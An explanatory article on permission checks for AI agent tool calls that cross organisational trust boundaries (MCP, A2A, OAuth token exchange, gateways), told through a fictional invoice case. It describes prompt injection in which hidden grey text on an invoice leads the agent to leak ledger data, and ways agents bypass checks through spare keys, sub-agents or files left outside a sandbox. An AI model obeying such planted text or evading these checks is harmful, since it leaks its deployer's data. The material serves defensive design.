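# Permission checks for AI agent tool calls that cross trust boundaries

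## Agents, principals and trust boundaries

In a permission check, a computer system decides whether to carry out a request or refuse it. Shared computers have run such checks for more than half a century, mostly on requests from people and from programs whose steps a programmer had fixed in advance. An AI agent is a new kind of requester, a program in which a language model chooses the next action. It can search a database, request a document from another company's system, or give part of a job to a second agent. The systems it deals with may belong to different organisations, each with its own users and rules, and the person the agent works for may have an account with only one of them.

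*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) argues that existing standards work well for simple agents inside one organisation but may fall short when the work crosses into another organisation or an agent continues without its user present. The whitepaper was written for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity.

### Agents and their tools

A language model only produces text, and the software around it turns some of that text into action. The software gives the model a list of tools, with each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. When the model picks a tool, the software sends the request and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. That request is a *tool call*, a structured request by an AI agent that makes a system outside the model read, write, send or run something. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani,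 Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, includes low-risk reads in its definition because they also need authorisation, even if less can go wrong.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives tool calls a common format, so that one agent can use tools from many suppliers. A company that wants to offer tools runs an MCP server. The agent's software contains an MCP client, which asks the server for its list of tools and then calls them. Without its metadata, a request for an invoice looks like this:

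```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_invoice",
    "arguments": { "invoice_number": "B-2087" }
  }
}
```

The tool name and arguments specify what the agent wants done but not who is asking, so the client also has to send a credential. South recounts that MCP's first version had no authentication and that its developers added it after feedback from users. The protocol has since spread widely. In the July 2026 release notes for the current version, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits.

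The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets the model choose which tools to call. The specification's chapter *Tools* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call. An agent can therefore make dozens of calls with nobody watching, in which case only the permission check can stop a bad one.

A second standard, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), covers communication between agents. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 became final in March 2026. An agent publishes a card that lists its skills and how to authenticate to it. Another agent can then send it a task and follow the task's status until the result arrives. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that the protocol treats the remote agent as opaque, so the sender never sees its tools, memory or plan. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* illustrates the two protocols' separate roles with a car repair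 shop, where a mechanic agent uses MCP to operate a diagnostic scanner and A2A to ask a parts supplier's agent for a part.

Developers often run an agent in a *sandbox*, an environment where a program can reach only the files and network addresses its operator has opened to it. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* distinguished complete isolation, where no information flows between compartments, from confinement, where a borrowed program may use data but cannot release it. An agent that has to work with outside systems needs a looser arrangement than either, so its sandbox must allow some connections out, with a rule for what may pass through each one.

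### One task, four crossings

In this fictional example, Maya works in accounts at a manufacturer called Alder. A supplier called Birch has sent Alder an invoice for 500 bearings. Maya asks her agent to check the invoice against Alder's records and resolve any discrepancies. The agent runs in a sandbox on Alder's servers and has to cross four trust boundaries to do the job.

1. The invoice lies in Alder's document store, outside the sandbox. The agent's request to open it leaves through a gateway that Alder's administrators control.
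2. The agent queries Alder's ledger and finds that the warehouse booked in only 450 bearings. Maya has an account in the ledger, with permission to read orders and approve payments.
3. The agent calls Birch's invoice tool, whose records list two shipments, one of 450 bearings and one of 50. Birch keeps its own list of users, on which Alder's account names mean nothing.
4. The agent hands the puzzle of the missing 50 to an agent that Birch runs. Birch's agent searches the shipping records and drafts a credit note, while Maya's agent sees only the status of the task and its result.

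Each of these lines is a *trust boundary*, where a call passes from one trust domain, sandbox or tool to another. A *trust domain* is a set of systems that share one source of identities and one set of rules. Alder's document store and ledger are in the same domain because both take their users from Alder's staff directory and follow Alder's policies. The agent leaves that domain only when it calls Birch.

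A *principal* is anyone or anything on whose authority a call can be made, and *authority* is what a principal may read, change or start. Maya, Alder and Birch are principals, and so are Maya's agent and Birch's agent. Saltzer and Schroeder called the principal the unit of accountability in a computer system. Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals around an agent in five layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the tools. The user's wishes and authority can differ from the organisation's. Alder may prohibit something that Maya asks for, and it may have installed tools that she has no right to use.

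When a call reaches the ledger, it needs both *authentication*, which establishes who is making the request, and *authorisation*, which decides whether to allow it. The ledger may authenticate a request from Maya's agent and still refuse to let the agent approve a payment. The *enforcement point* is the component that can stop a call before it takes effect.

The evidence for both decisions usually travels in a *token*, a signed, time-limited credential. For the ledger query it might hold the following:

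| Field | What it records | Value in the ledger query |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Who created and signed the token | Alder's sign-in service |
| Subject | Whom the token concerns | Maya |
| Audience | Which service may accept it | Alder's ledger |
| Scope | Which operations it permits | Read orders and delivery records |
| Expiry | When it stops working | Ten minutes after issue |

The audience field helps prevent a token sent across a trust boundary from being reused at another service. Suppose Alder's ledger accepted any token with a valid Alder signature, and Maya's agent sent such a token to Birch's tool. Somebody at Birch could then present the token to the ledger and read Alder's books as Maya. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) sets two rules to prevent this. An MCP server must reject any token that was not issued for it, and it must not pass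 a client's token on to another service. To call another service, it must obtain a separate token, for instance by token exchange, which trades one token for another. The document also recommends short token lifetimes, since a thief can use a stolen token only until it expires.

The token in the table names Maya but not her agent, which sends it. A *delegation chain* is the ordered record of who passed authority to whom, from the person to the agent making the call. Here it runs from Maya to her agent and, for the last part of the job, on to Birch's agent. A sound chain follows the rule of *attenuation*, which means each step may narrow authority but never widen it. Maya can approve payments, but she gives her agent only the right to read orders and query suppliers. Her agent passes on even less, only a question about one invoice. Under this rule, Birch's agent cannot gain the power to approve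 Alder's payments, however many further agents it brings in.

### The confused deputy

Birch's agent also holds authority that did not come from Maya, because Birch has given it access to the shipping records of all its customers. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described a weakness of programs that draw authority from two sources, using an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

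Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics about its own use to a file in its home directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory. The company's billing records were stored there too. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

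Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which one applied to a given write. Banning file names in the home directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there, and a list of sensitive files would have needed updating with every new file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to favour the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it.

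A *confused deputy* is a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. MCP's rules reflect Hardy's distinction between names and capabilities. A server may give an agent a handle, such as the number of an open dispute, to use in later calls. Where callers authenticate, the specification treats the handle as only a name and advises the server to check on each call that the caller is authorised to use it. A customer who guesses the number of someone else's dispute should therefore not gain access to it.

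Maya's agent can become a confused deputy by reading a document. Suppose someone has added an instruction to the Birch invoice, in tiny grey type, to look up the bank details of all Alder's suppliers and include them in the query to Birch. Suppose Alder has also, for convenience, given the agent a token for everything Maya may read. If the model follows the instruction and the agent calls the ledger, the ledger returns the records because the token is genuine and Maya is entitled to see them, even though the person who added the instruction has no access to the ledger.

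Security researchers call this *prompt injection*: an outsider places text where a model will read it, to steer what the model does. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a way around authorisation, in which untrusted content leads an agent to act with the human user's authority. They separate the record of who passed authority to whom from the record of where each piece of information came from. In Maya's case the delegation record is valid, running from Maya to her agent to the ledger. Only the information record shows that a supplier's document prompted the lookup, so a check that consults the delegation record alone will let the call through.

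Capabilities would help an agent less than they would have helped the compiler at Tymshare. The compiler's code fixed which output went where, so with two capabilities it could have used the right one each time. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), points out that an agent instead chooses each step as it runs, based on a context that mixes instructions with outside text. A sentence planted in that text can lead the agent to use a valid capability for the wrong purpose.

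### Why agents strain older designs

Nearly all later work on access control draws on two of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles. *Least privilege* holds that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. *Complete mediation* holds that the system must check that every access to every object is authorised. They argued that complete mediation therefore requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be sceptical of any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because authority may have changed since.

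Both principles would help Maya. The narrow token in the table would have stopped the search for bank details, because it covers only orders and delivery records. It would not have stopped a planted instruction to send Birch the prices Alder pays Birch's competitors, which the agent can read in the orders. Complete mediation requires a check at each of the four crossings, and A2A includes part of this. According to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from the open-source agent infrastructure project AGNTCY, version 1.0 of A2A requires an authorisation check on every operation. For requests to read or cancel a task, that check must come before any lookup that might reveal whether the task exists.

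Least privilege is harder to apply, because someone has to know what the job requires. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the agent receives its authority. Maya did not know that any bearings were missing when she gave her instruction, so she could not have foreseen a call to Birch's tool, let alone a task for Birch's agent. If a grant covers only the foreseeable steps, the work stops at the first unexpected one, but widening the grant to cover every possible step increases what an attacker could do with a planted instruction.

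Maya's wording adds to the difficulty because "clear up any difference" might or might not include accepting a credit note. South notes that in ordinary software, a button click is a clear and auditable sign of what the user wants. An agent may receive a scanned invoice and a spoken command, and has to infer from them how much authority the user meant to give it.

Alder also cannot solve the problem by blocking all influence from outside text, because the agent needs the invoice number and quantity from the invoice to make the next call. Zhou and Zhang argue that information may inform a decision without granting authority. For example, a supplier's document can provide facts about a delivery but cannot authorize the release of Alder's data. To enforce this distinction, a system must track where each piece of information came from and what each source may decide, and ordinary tokens don't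 record either.

Zhou and Zhang work through a case much like Maya's, in which an assistant prepares a report from approved records and delivers it to an outside recipient. They find a separate decision at every boundary: whether to read the records, send them to an outside processing service, share the draft with a reviewing agent, and release the result. They conclude that each of these decisions needs its own permission, since an agent that may open a document is not necessarily free to send it on. Similarly, Maya's agent may be allowed to read Alder's orders but not to show them to Birch, and Birch may let it look up an invoice but not assign work to Birch's own agent.

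## Finding the boundaries and placing the checks

The agent's list of tools is an incomplete guide to the boundaries Alder needs to check, because an agent can also change things by running code or saving a file. Alder's administrators need to list every path by which Maya's agent can cause an effect, note who controls the identities and rules at the far end of each path, and put an enforcement point on it.

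| Path | Who controls identities and rules at the far end | Where a check can go |
|---|---|---|
| Open the invoice in the document store | Alder | Gateway at the sandbox's exit; the store itself |
| Query the ledger | Alder | Gateway; the ledger itself |
| Call Birch's invoice tool | Birch | Gateway on the way out; Birch's tool on arrival |
| Give a task to Birch's agent | Birch | Gateway on the way out; Birch's agent on arrival |
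| Send text to a model that another company hosts | The model's host | Gateway |
| Run code that opens a network connection | Whoever runs the address | Sandbox |
| Save a file that another program opens later | Alder, but with the other program's permissions | Sandbox's file rules |

The last three paths are easy to miss. A hosted model receives whatever the agent gives it to read, which may include ledger records. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a prototype in which a coding agent can reach even its own model only through the checkpoint that handles all its other requests. Saved files matter because they can take effect after the agent has finished. In most of the seven sandbox escapes the paper cites, the agent stayed inside the sandbox but left a file that a program outside later ran.

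The list also goes out of date. Surapani and colleagues recommend recording which data sources can influence an agent, which other agents it can start, and who is responsible for it. They would require new approval whenever someone adds a tool or changes a tool's description, since either can give the agent new powers without any change to its own code.

### Six places for a check

Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put an enforcement point. The places differ in what information about a call is available to the check and which calls the check can stop.

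A guard *beside the model* checks each call the model proposes before the surrounding software sends it. The guard has access to the tool's name and arguments and adds little delay, but it may lack information about the record the call would access. A sub-agent or script that contacts the tool directly bypasses the guard.

The *orchestrator* is the software around the model that sends its tool calls and starts any sub-agents. A check here has the most information about the task, including the user's instruction, the earlier steps and, if the orchestrator tracks it, the source of each piece of information. It can therefore stop a harmful sequence whose steps are acceptable on their own, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an email. But the check covers only calls that agents built on the same framework make through that framework.

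A *wrapper around the tool* is code that receives calls to one tool. It can enforce exact limits on the arguments, such as a maximum payment or a list of permitted recipients, whichever model the agent uses. It cannot detect side effects inside the tool, and software that contacts the underlying service directly bypasses it.

A *gateway* is a server between agents and many tools. It can check the token, the operation and the object requested, and it can stop any call on the routes it controls. It may not receive the user's request or any record of which document prompted the call. It also can't check or stop traffic on other routes.

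The *operating-system sandbox* can close off other routes by letting the agent connect only to the gateway, but it cannot evaluate what passes through a permitted connection. Surapani and colleagues note that a sandbox may stop a command that deletes a disk but cannot determine whether an email falls within the user's task.

The *receiving service* makes the last check. It can check the exact record and operation requested, and it can refuse a call regardless of the route it took. But it can often identify only the credential's holder, so a misused token with broad permissions will pass.

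A check placed close to the resource has more power to stop a call than one placed close to the model, but less information about the task. Surapani and colleagues draw this from published designs and a worked case rather than from a trial of all six placements on the same calls. They recommend combining several placements.

### Maya's agent tries to send a ledger extract

Suppose the tiny grey text on Birch's invoice is an instruction for the agent to attach Alder's full order list, including competitors' prices, to its query. The ledger returns the list because the agent is allowed to read orders, and the agent calls Birch's invoice tool with the list attached. The table follows the method of Surapani and colleagues, who traced a similar case in which a calendar invitation contains an instruction for an assistant to send salary details to an outside address.

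| Placement | Facts it has | Could it stop the extract? |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | Tool name, message and attachment | Yes, if a rule bars such attachments. It cannot tell that the invoice prompted this one unless the orchestrator supplies that fact. |
| Orchestrator | Maya's request, the ledger query and the source of the instruction | Yes. Maya did not ask for the extract to go to Birch, and a supplier's document prompted the attachment. |
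| Wrapper around the tool | Recipient and attachment | Yes, by barring attachments to suppliers, which would also block an extract that Maya wanted to send. |
| Gateway | Token, destination and arguments | Yes, with the same broad rule. A finer rule needs facts about the task. |
| Sandbox | Program and network address | Only by cutting off Birch, which would also stop the legitimate query. |
| Receiving service (Birch's tool) | Alder's credential and the request | Unlikely. Alder may send queries, and Birch has no reason of its own to refuse the data. |

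Surapani and colleagues conclude that only a check in the receiving service is guaranteed to refuse a call that bypasses the orchestrator. Alder cannot rely on such a check, because the receiving service belongs to the company that would gain from the leak. Alder's last dependable check is the gateway, provided the sandbox blocks every other outbound route.

Narrower read permission would help more than any of these. If the ledger gave the agent only Alder's orders with Birch, the extract would contain nothing about competitors. With broader access, the agent could still type a few of their prices into an ordinary query, which a ban on attachments would miss. Commey's prototype had the same weakness. Two of 74 attacks succeeded, both by hiding a secret in traffic to a permitted address.

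### A deployed gateway: Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a gateway of this kind as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. The gateway's permission feature, Policy, became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, AWS argues that a model cannot enforce its own limits because nobody can trust its plan. Checks written into each tool are more robust, but they become hard to audit as the number of tools grows.

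If Alder used AgentCore, a call would go through four steps:

1. The agent sends the call to the gateway with a token, and the gateway authenticates the caller.
2. The gateway passes the facts of the call to a policy engine. AWS's *Schema constraints* lists the caller's identity and the claims in the token, the tool's name, the gateway and the tool's inputs.
3. The engine compares those facts with Alder's rules, written in a language called Cedar, and refuses any call that no rule permits.
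4. If the answer is yes, the gateway contacts the tool, using credentials that administrators have set up for that tool. If the answer is no, the agent receives an error message that policy forbids the call.

Some of the facts in step 2 are more reliable than others, because the model cannot alter the claims in a signed token but writes the inputs itself. Alder could permit a query to Birch only when the token shows that the user is in the accounts department and the attachment field is empty. That rule would stop the extract without having to detect the grey text.

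The gateway also hides tools that a caller could never use. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* explains that the engine evaluates each call separately on its full inputs, so a call to a listed tool can still be denied.

Since 17 June 2026, rules in AWS's gateway have also been able to screen inputs and outputs for prompt injection and sensitive data, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). By August, rules could also take account of earlier calls in the same session, according to HKU SPACE's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of AWS's announcement. For example, a rule can permit a sale of shares only if someone approved the same sale within the past hour. Alder could use session history to refuse every call to Birch once the agent has read the ledger, but this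 would block legitimate calls, because the agent has to read the ledger to learn what to ask Birch.

The engine evaluates only MCP *tools*. An MCP server can also offer *resources*, such as documents, and *prompts*, which are ready-made instructions, and the gateway always allows requests for these. If Alder published ledger records as resources, no gateway rule would protect them.

Rules based on session history also have limitations, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. The caller supplies the session number, so a limit of ten calls per session resets when the caller opens a new session. The gateway and all its targets must also be in the same AWS account and region, so these rules could not govern an agent that Birch hosts in its own account.

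An administrator can also leave the engine in a mode that records decisions without enforcing them. AWS provides this mode for testing rules on live traffic, and *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* warns that no rule can block anything while it is on. The engine enforces decisions by default when a customer connects it through the gateway's API, but in an early version of AWS's toolkit for defining cloud systems in code, it only records them by default. The sign of this mistake is logged refusals for calls that went ahead.

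### One gateway, or a check in every service?

Michael Schwartz, founder of the identity software company Gluu, criticised reliance on a single gateway at a conference for MCP developers in New York in April 2026. According to Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through*, he said that such a design implies trust in all traffic beyond the gateway, which "zero trust" seeks to avoid. *Zero Trust Architecture*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines zero trust as protecting individual resources instead of sections of a network, since a position inside the network is no longer good evidence that a request is safe. If an intruder took over a reporting server behind Alder's gateway, a ledger that trusted all internal traffic would answer the intruder's queries.

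Schwartz proposes a policy engine in each service. In the abstract of the talk, in the programme of MCP Dev Summit North America (2026), the proposal also covers the agent, the gateway and the database, and requires all the engines' decisions to stay consistent and explainable. This design produces more decision logs and more work for the people who have to use them.

AWS's concern about scattered checks applies less to this proposal than to rules written into each tool's code. Schwartz also favours Cedar, so an organisation could write its rules once and distribute them to many engines, though it would have to keep every copy up to date.

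At MCP Dev Summit North America, Lorenzo Verna of the security company Denied and a fellow speaker argued for a third option, moving the main boundary to the host, the application that runs the agent, because it has the most context. A check there would have the facts needed to recognise the planted instruction, but it would not cover calls made outside the application.

Where Alder should place its checks depends on who owns the system receiving the call. The ledger should check every request itself, because Alder controls it and internal systems can reach it without passing through the gateway. Alder cannot install a policy engine at Birch, so it still needs a gateway to check data leaving the company. A check in the orchestrator is worth adding because it can use information about the task, but the ledger and gateway checks should not depend on it.

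### Common faults and how to find them

An agent may get around the check by using a spare key it finds in a configuration file, starting a sub-agent that has its own credentials, or using a network address that someone forgot to close. Administrators can detect this by comparing logs to find requests that the ledger served but for which the gateway recorded no decision. To test for such routes, Alder can set the gateway to refuse everything and then try each path on its list from inside the sandbox.

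The tester should look for the attack's effect, since a refusal message does not prove that nothing happened. Commey judged the 74 attacks by examining files, service logs and the later behaviour of other programs. A list of permitted tools let 66 attacks succeed, and adding a typical command sandbox reduced that to 56. The prototype, which sends every request through one broker, let two succeed and held 14 for a person to review. It also interfered with legitimate work: 43 of 46 ordinary operations were completed, but only four of seven longer workflows.

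**A check at login only** approves an account or a set of tools before work begins and then lets every call through. The log shows one decision at the start of a session and none for the calls that follow. Surapani and colleagues consider this weaker than ordinary consent to an app's permissions, because nobody yet knows which calls the agent will make. They propose a test in which a user authorises an agent to query a database for an hour but withdraws permission after 45 minutes. Queries before the withdrawal must succeed, and a query at minute 50 must fail. Alder should also try a forbidden input in an otherwise valid session.

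**An object can change between check and use.** A check often approves a name, such as a file path, and a later step acts on whatever the name refers to by then. Maya's agent might get approval to send a file containing a short query, and another program might then replace the contents with the ledger extract before the upload. Commey proposes identifying the actual object, basing the decision on it, and confirming at the moment of use that it is still the same one. For an attachment, the system can compare a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. Human approval needs the same protection, so the prototype ties each approval to one agent, one request and one object, and accepts it only once.

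Tools can change after approval too. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a tool that starts sending data to an outside service while its name and inputs stay the same. Surapani and colleagues recommend tying approval to the tool's version and a hash of its description, but a hidden change in the tool's behaviour may not affect either.

An auditor can't detect a swapped file from a log that records only names. The log needs the file's hash from both the decision and the upload, so that the auditor can compare them. A tester can swap the file between the two steps and confirm that the upload fails. The prototype was designed around this problem, but seven of the eight flaws Commey found in it during development were gaps between a name and its object. Researchers have given the problem little attention in coding agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*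 (2026), a review of the field, lists two papers on gaps between check and use, compared with six on access control.

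## Whose authority a tool call carries

A check in the right place still has to look up the right permissions. When Maya's agent queries the ledger, the call can carry Maya's authority, the agent's own, or a combination of the two. Alder decides which by choosing the agent's credential.

### Three ways to present an agent

With *impersonation*, the agent presents a token that names only Maya. The ledger applies Maya's permissions, so the agent cannot exceed them, but the ledger cannot distinguish the agent's requests from hers. Alder therefore cannot write a ledger rule that lets Maya approve payments but stops her agent from doing so. If the agent approved one, the log would record Maya as the approver.

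A *service account* belongs to a program instead of a person. An agent that uses one appears in the ledger's log under its own name, and Alder can limit what it does. But the account does not identify whether the agent is working for Maya or for a trainee, so the ledger gives both the same answers. The account also needs every permission that any user's task might require.

With *delegation*, the token names both Maya and the agent, and the ledger can apply limits to each.

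| The agent acts as | Whom the ledger can identify | When the choice is defensible |
|---|---|---|
| Maya (impersonation) | Maya | An older system accepts only personal accounts, the token is narrow and short-lived, and a gateway records that an agent used it |
| Itself (service account) | The agent | The job serves no particular person, such as a nightly stock count, or every user may see all the results |
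| Itself on behalf of Maya (delegation) | Maya and the agent | The agent works for one person among many with different permissions |

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, take the stricter position that agents should never impersonate users and should act only under a user's delegation. That would rule out the nightly stock count, which no user delegates, but it suits a job like Maya's.

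*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as principals in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. An API key is a secret string that a program sends to prove it may use a service. When several agents share one, the service cannot even tell which agent is calling.

### The "speaks for" calculus

The difference between impersonation and delegation has had a precise form since 1992, when Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, published a logic for working out whose authority a request carries. In this logic, "A says s" means that the system may treat statement s as coming from principal A. The arrow in A ⇒ B means "A speaks for B". Three rules are enough for Maya's case:

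```
Speaks for:  if A ⇒ B and A says s, then B says s
Quoting:     A|B says s  means  A says (B says s)
Handoff:     if X ⇒ A and X says (B ⇒ A), then B ⇒ A
```

The handoff rule lets a principal, or anyone who already speaks for it, appoint another principal to speak for it. Suppose Maya says "Agent ⇒ Maya". The agent now speaks for her. If it then sends "approve the payment", the first rule turns this into "Maya says approve the payment", and the ledger pays. This impersonation covers everything Maya may do. Lampson and colleagues mention a weaker version that applies only to some statements, such as requests to read a file.

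For delegation they add a new principal, "B for A", which means B acting on A's behalf. An axiom states that A and B|A together speak for it. Both parties have to consent, and the proof for Maya's agent takes five steps:

```
1. Maya says (Agent|Maya ⇒ Agent for Maya)
      Maya delegates.
2. Agent|Maya says (Agent|Maya ⇒ Agent for Maya)
      The agent accepts.
3. (Maya and Agent|Maya) says (Agent|Maya ⇒ Agent for Maya)
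      This combines steps 1 and 2.
4. (Maya and Agent|Maya) ⇒ Agent for Maya
      This is the axiom.
5. Agent|Maya ⇒ Agent for Maya
      This follows from steps 3 and 4 by handoff.
```

The agent can now send the ledger "Maya says: read the Birch order". Because of step 5, the ledger treats this as a request from "Agent for Maya" and looks for that principal on its access list. Alder can allow "Agent for Maya" to read orders but allow only "Maya" to approve payments. The ledger then rejects the agent's request to approve the payment, because the proof does not show that the agent speaks for Maya herself.

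The agent has to quote Maya each time it uses her authority. Lampson and colleagues chose this form so that B would not speak for "B for A" by mistake. Quoting also addresses the fault in Hardy's compiler, because each request specifies whose authority it uses.

A quoted statement such as "Agent|Maya says s" does not establish that Maya ever said s, because the agent could be mistaken or lying. This limit matters more for agents than for the workstations and servers the paper was written about. The proof shows that the agent may act for Maya, but not that she wanted this particular query. All five steps would still hold if an instruction planted in an invoice had prompted the request.

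The paper's delegations expire after about 30 minutes unless the user's side renews them. For jobs that continue after the user logs out, Lampson and colleagues suggested a permanently available program to renew the credentials, but they had not worked out the details.

### Token exchange, step by step

Most current systems handle delegation through OAuth, a family of standards that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. An *authorisation server*, here Alder's sign-in service, issues the tokens that grant this access. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines a way to trade one token for another.

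Suppose Alder also runs a records agent, which specialises in searching the ledger. Maya's agent asks it to find the missing bearings. The exchanges go as follows:

1. Maya signs in, and the sign-in service issues a token about her. A field called `may_act` can name her agent as a party that may act for her.
2. Maya's agent sends the service two tokens: Maya's, as the *subject token*, and one that identifies the agent, as the *actor token*. The request also states where the agent will use the new token and which scope it wants.
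3. The service validates both tokens, consults `may_act` and Alder's policy, and decides whether to allow the delegation.
4. It issues a token whose subject is Maya and whose actor is her agent.
5. To bring in the records agent, the system repeats the exchange with the token from step 4 as the subject token and the records agent's own token as the actor token.
6. The records agent presents the result to the ledger.

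Decoded, the final token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.alder.example",
  "sub": "maya",
  "aud": "https://ledger.alder.example",
  "scope": "orders.read deliveries.read",
  "exp": 1796461800,
  "act": {
    "sub": "records-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "mayas-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` field names the current actor, and each `act` field nested inside it names an earlier one. Maya authorised her agent, which then brought in the records agent, so the outer field names the records agent and the nested field names Maya's agent. Step 2 needs the actor token because without it the request can produce only an impersonation token, which names Maya but not the agent.

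The standard requires the ledger to base access decisions only on the top-level fields and the current actor. The ledger may therefore use Maya's identity, the scope, the expiry time and the identity of the records agent. The entry for Maya's agent is for information only. If Alder wants to refuse work that has passed through a particular agent, the sign-in service has to apply that rule when it issues the token.

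The nested entries call for caution partly because they carry no signatures of their own. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* (2026), an anonymous note to the IETF's OAuth working group, argues that a compromised agent could combine genuine tokens from separate jobs and get the authorisation server to sign a record of a handover that never took place. The note bases this on the text of the standard and reports no test on a live system. It recommends the `may_act` field as a partial defence, since the field limits who can become the next actor but cannot help if that actor is compromised. A false record could harm even a service that obeys the IETF's rule, because auditors may rely on the chain to decide who was responsible.

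Two drafts are meant to close such gaps. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six formats for preserving and validating an actor chain, some of which disclose only part of it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common way to describe actors across several types of token. It separates three identities that systems often treat as one: the software registered with the authorisation server, the principal who authorises the work, and the actor who carries it out. If Alder registered one application and ran 50 agents in it, the registration alone would not show which agent made a call.

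### Effective authority is an intersection

A token can record a chain correctly and still permit too much. To enforce attenuation, a system has to calculate what remains of the user's authority after every handover. The rule is an intersection of sets:

```
effective authority = user's permissions
                      ∩ agent's grant
                      ∩ each later delegate's grant
```

An operation survives only if it appears in every set. Suppose the records agent passes part of its search to a delivery agent, making three hops from Maya. The four sets are:

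- **Maya's permissions:** read orders, read deliveries, read bank details, approve payments
- **Grant to Maya's agent:** read orders, read deliveries, correct deliveries
- **Grant to the records agent:** read orders, read deliveries, correct deliveries, read bank details
- **Grant to the delivery agent:** read deliveries, correct deliveries

Alder gives every agent in the accounts department the same standard grant, so Maya's agent has the "correct deliveries" permission even though Maya does not. Alder withholds that permission from anyone who approves payments, so that nobody can both change the record of what arrived and approve payment for it.

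Now suppose Alder replaces Maya's set with a service account that can perform all five operations, because the agent's users need different operations.

| After | Starting from Maya's permissions | Starting from the service account |
|---|---|---|
| Hop 1: Maya's agent | Read orders, read deliveries | Read orders, read deliveries, correct deliveries |
| Hop 2: records agent | Read orders, read deliveries | Read orders, read deliveries, correct deliveries |
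| Hop 3: delivery agent | Read deliveries | Read deliveries, correct deliveries |

In the middle column, "correct deliveries" disappears at the first hop because Maya lacks it. "Read bank details" also disappears there and does not return at the second hop, even though both Maya and the records agent have it. In the right-hand column, every hop satisfies attenuation, but the last agent can still alter delivery records. If asked to resolve a discrepancy, it could change 450 bearings to 500 to match the invoice.

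A service account further down the chain causes a different fault. If the records agent called the ledger under its own account, only its own grant would apply. It could then become a confused deputy, reading bank details on behalf of an agent that has no right to them.

Ibrahim and Li build the intersection into the permission system. In their design, an agent may open a folder only if a chain of delegation connects it to a user who may open that folder and the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation the folder belongs to. The system checks both conditions when the call is made, so an agent loses access as soon as either fails. A token is less flexible because its contents stay fixed after it is issued.

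Their delegations can also carry conditions, such as an expiry time, a location, approval by several people or a limit on the number of onward handovers. If Maya allowed one handover, her agent could bring in the records agent, but the records agent could not bring in the delivery agent. Ibrahim and Li support the design with formal proofs and with speed tests on large synthetic models, so we don't yet know how well it would work with a real company's permissions.

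Intersections also require a shared vocabulary. If one grant lists "edit deliveries" and the next lists "read deliveries", a simple comparison finds no overlap, although most people would expect editing to include reading. Ibrahim and Li leave policy writers in each field to define which permissions include others.

In OAuth, the authorisation server is the natural place to do the calculation. The ledger cannot reconstruct it from the token, which lists the actors but not what each was granted. RFC 8693 suggests limiting abuse with scope and short lifetimes, but the issuing server's policy determines how much each new token permits. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles a single handover well but lacks support for longer chains.

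### Why a token must name its audience

A correct scope offers little protection if a token works at the wrong service. Under the IETF's standard, a client that requests one token for several services is requesting every listed scope at every listed service. An agent that requests a single token to read the ledger and write to the document store is therefore also requesting permission to write to the ledger. The agent can avoid this by requesting a separate token for each service.

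The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) chapter makes the audience part of every request for a token. If Maya's agent calls Birch's invoice tool for the first time, the process runs like this:

1. The agent's client calls Birch's MCP server without a token. The server refuses with error 401 and indicates where to find its authorisation details, often with the scope the call needs.
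2. The client reads those details and finds the authorisation server that Birch uses.
3. The client requests a token and gives the address of Birch's MCP server in a field called `resource`. Maya approves the request in a browser, provided Birch has an account that can stand for her.
4. The client confirms that the reply came from the authorisation server it chose, by comparing the issuer named in the reply with the one it recorded.
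5. The client sends the token with every web request, and Birch's server validates it each time, including its audience.

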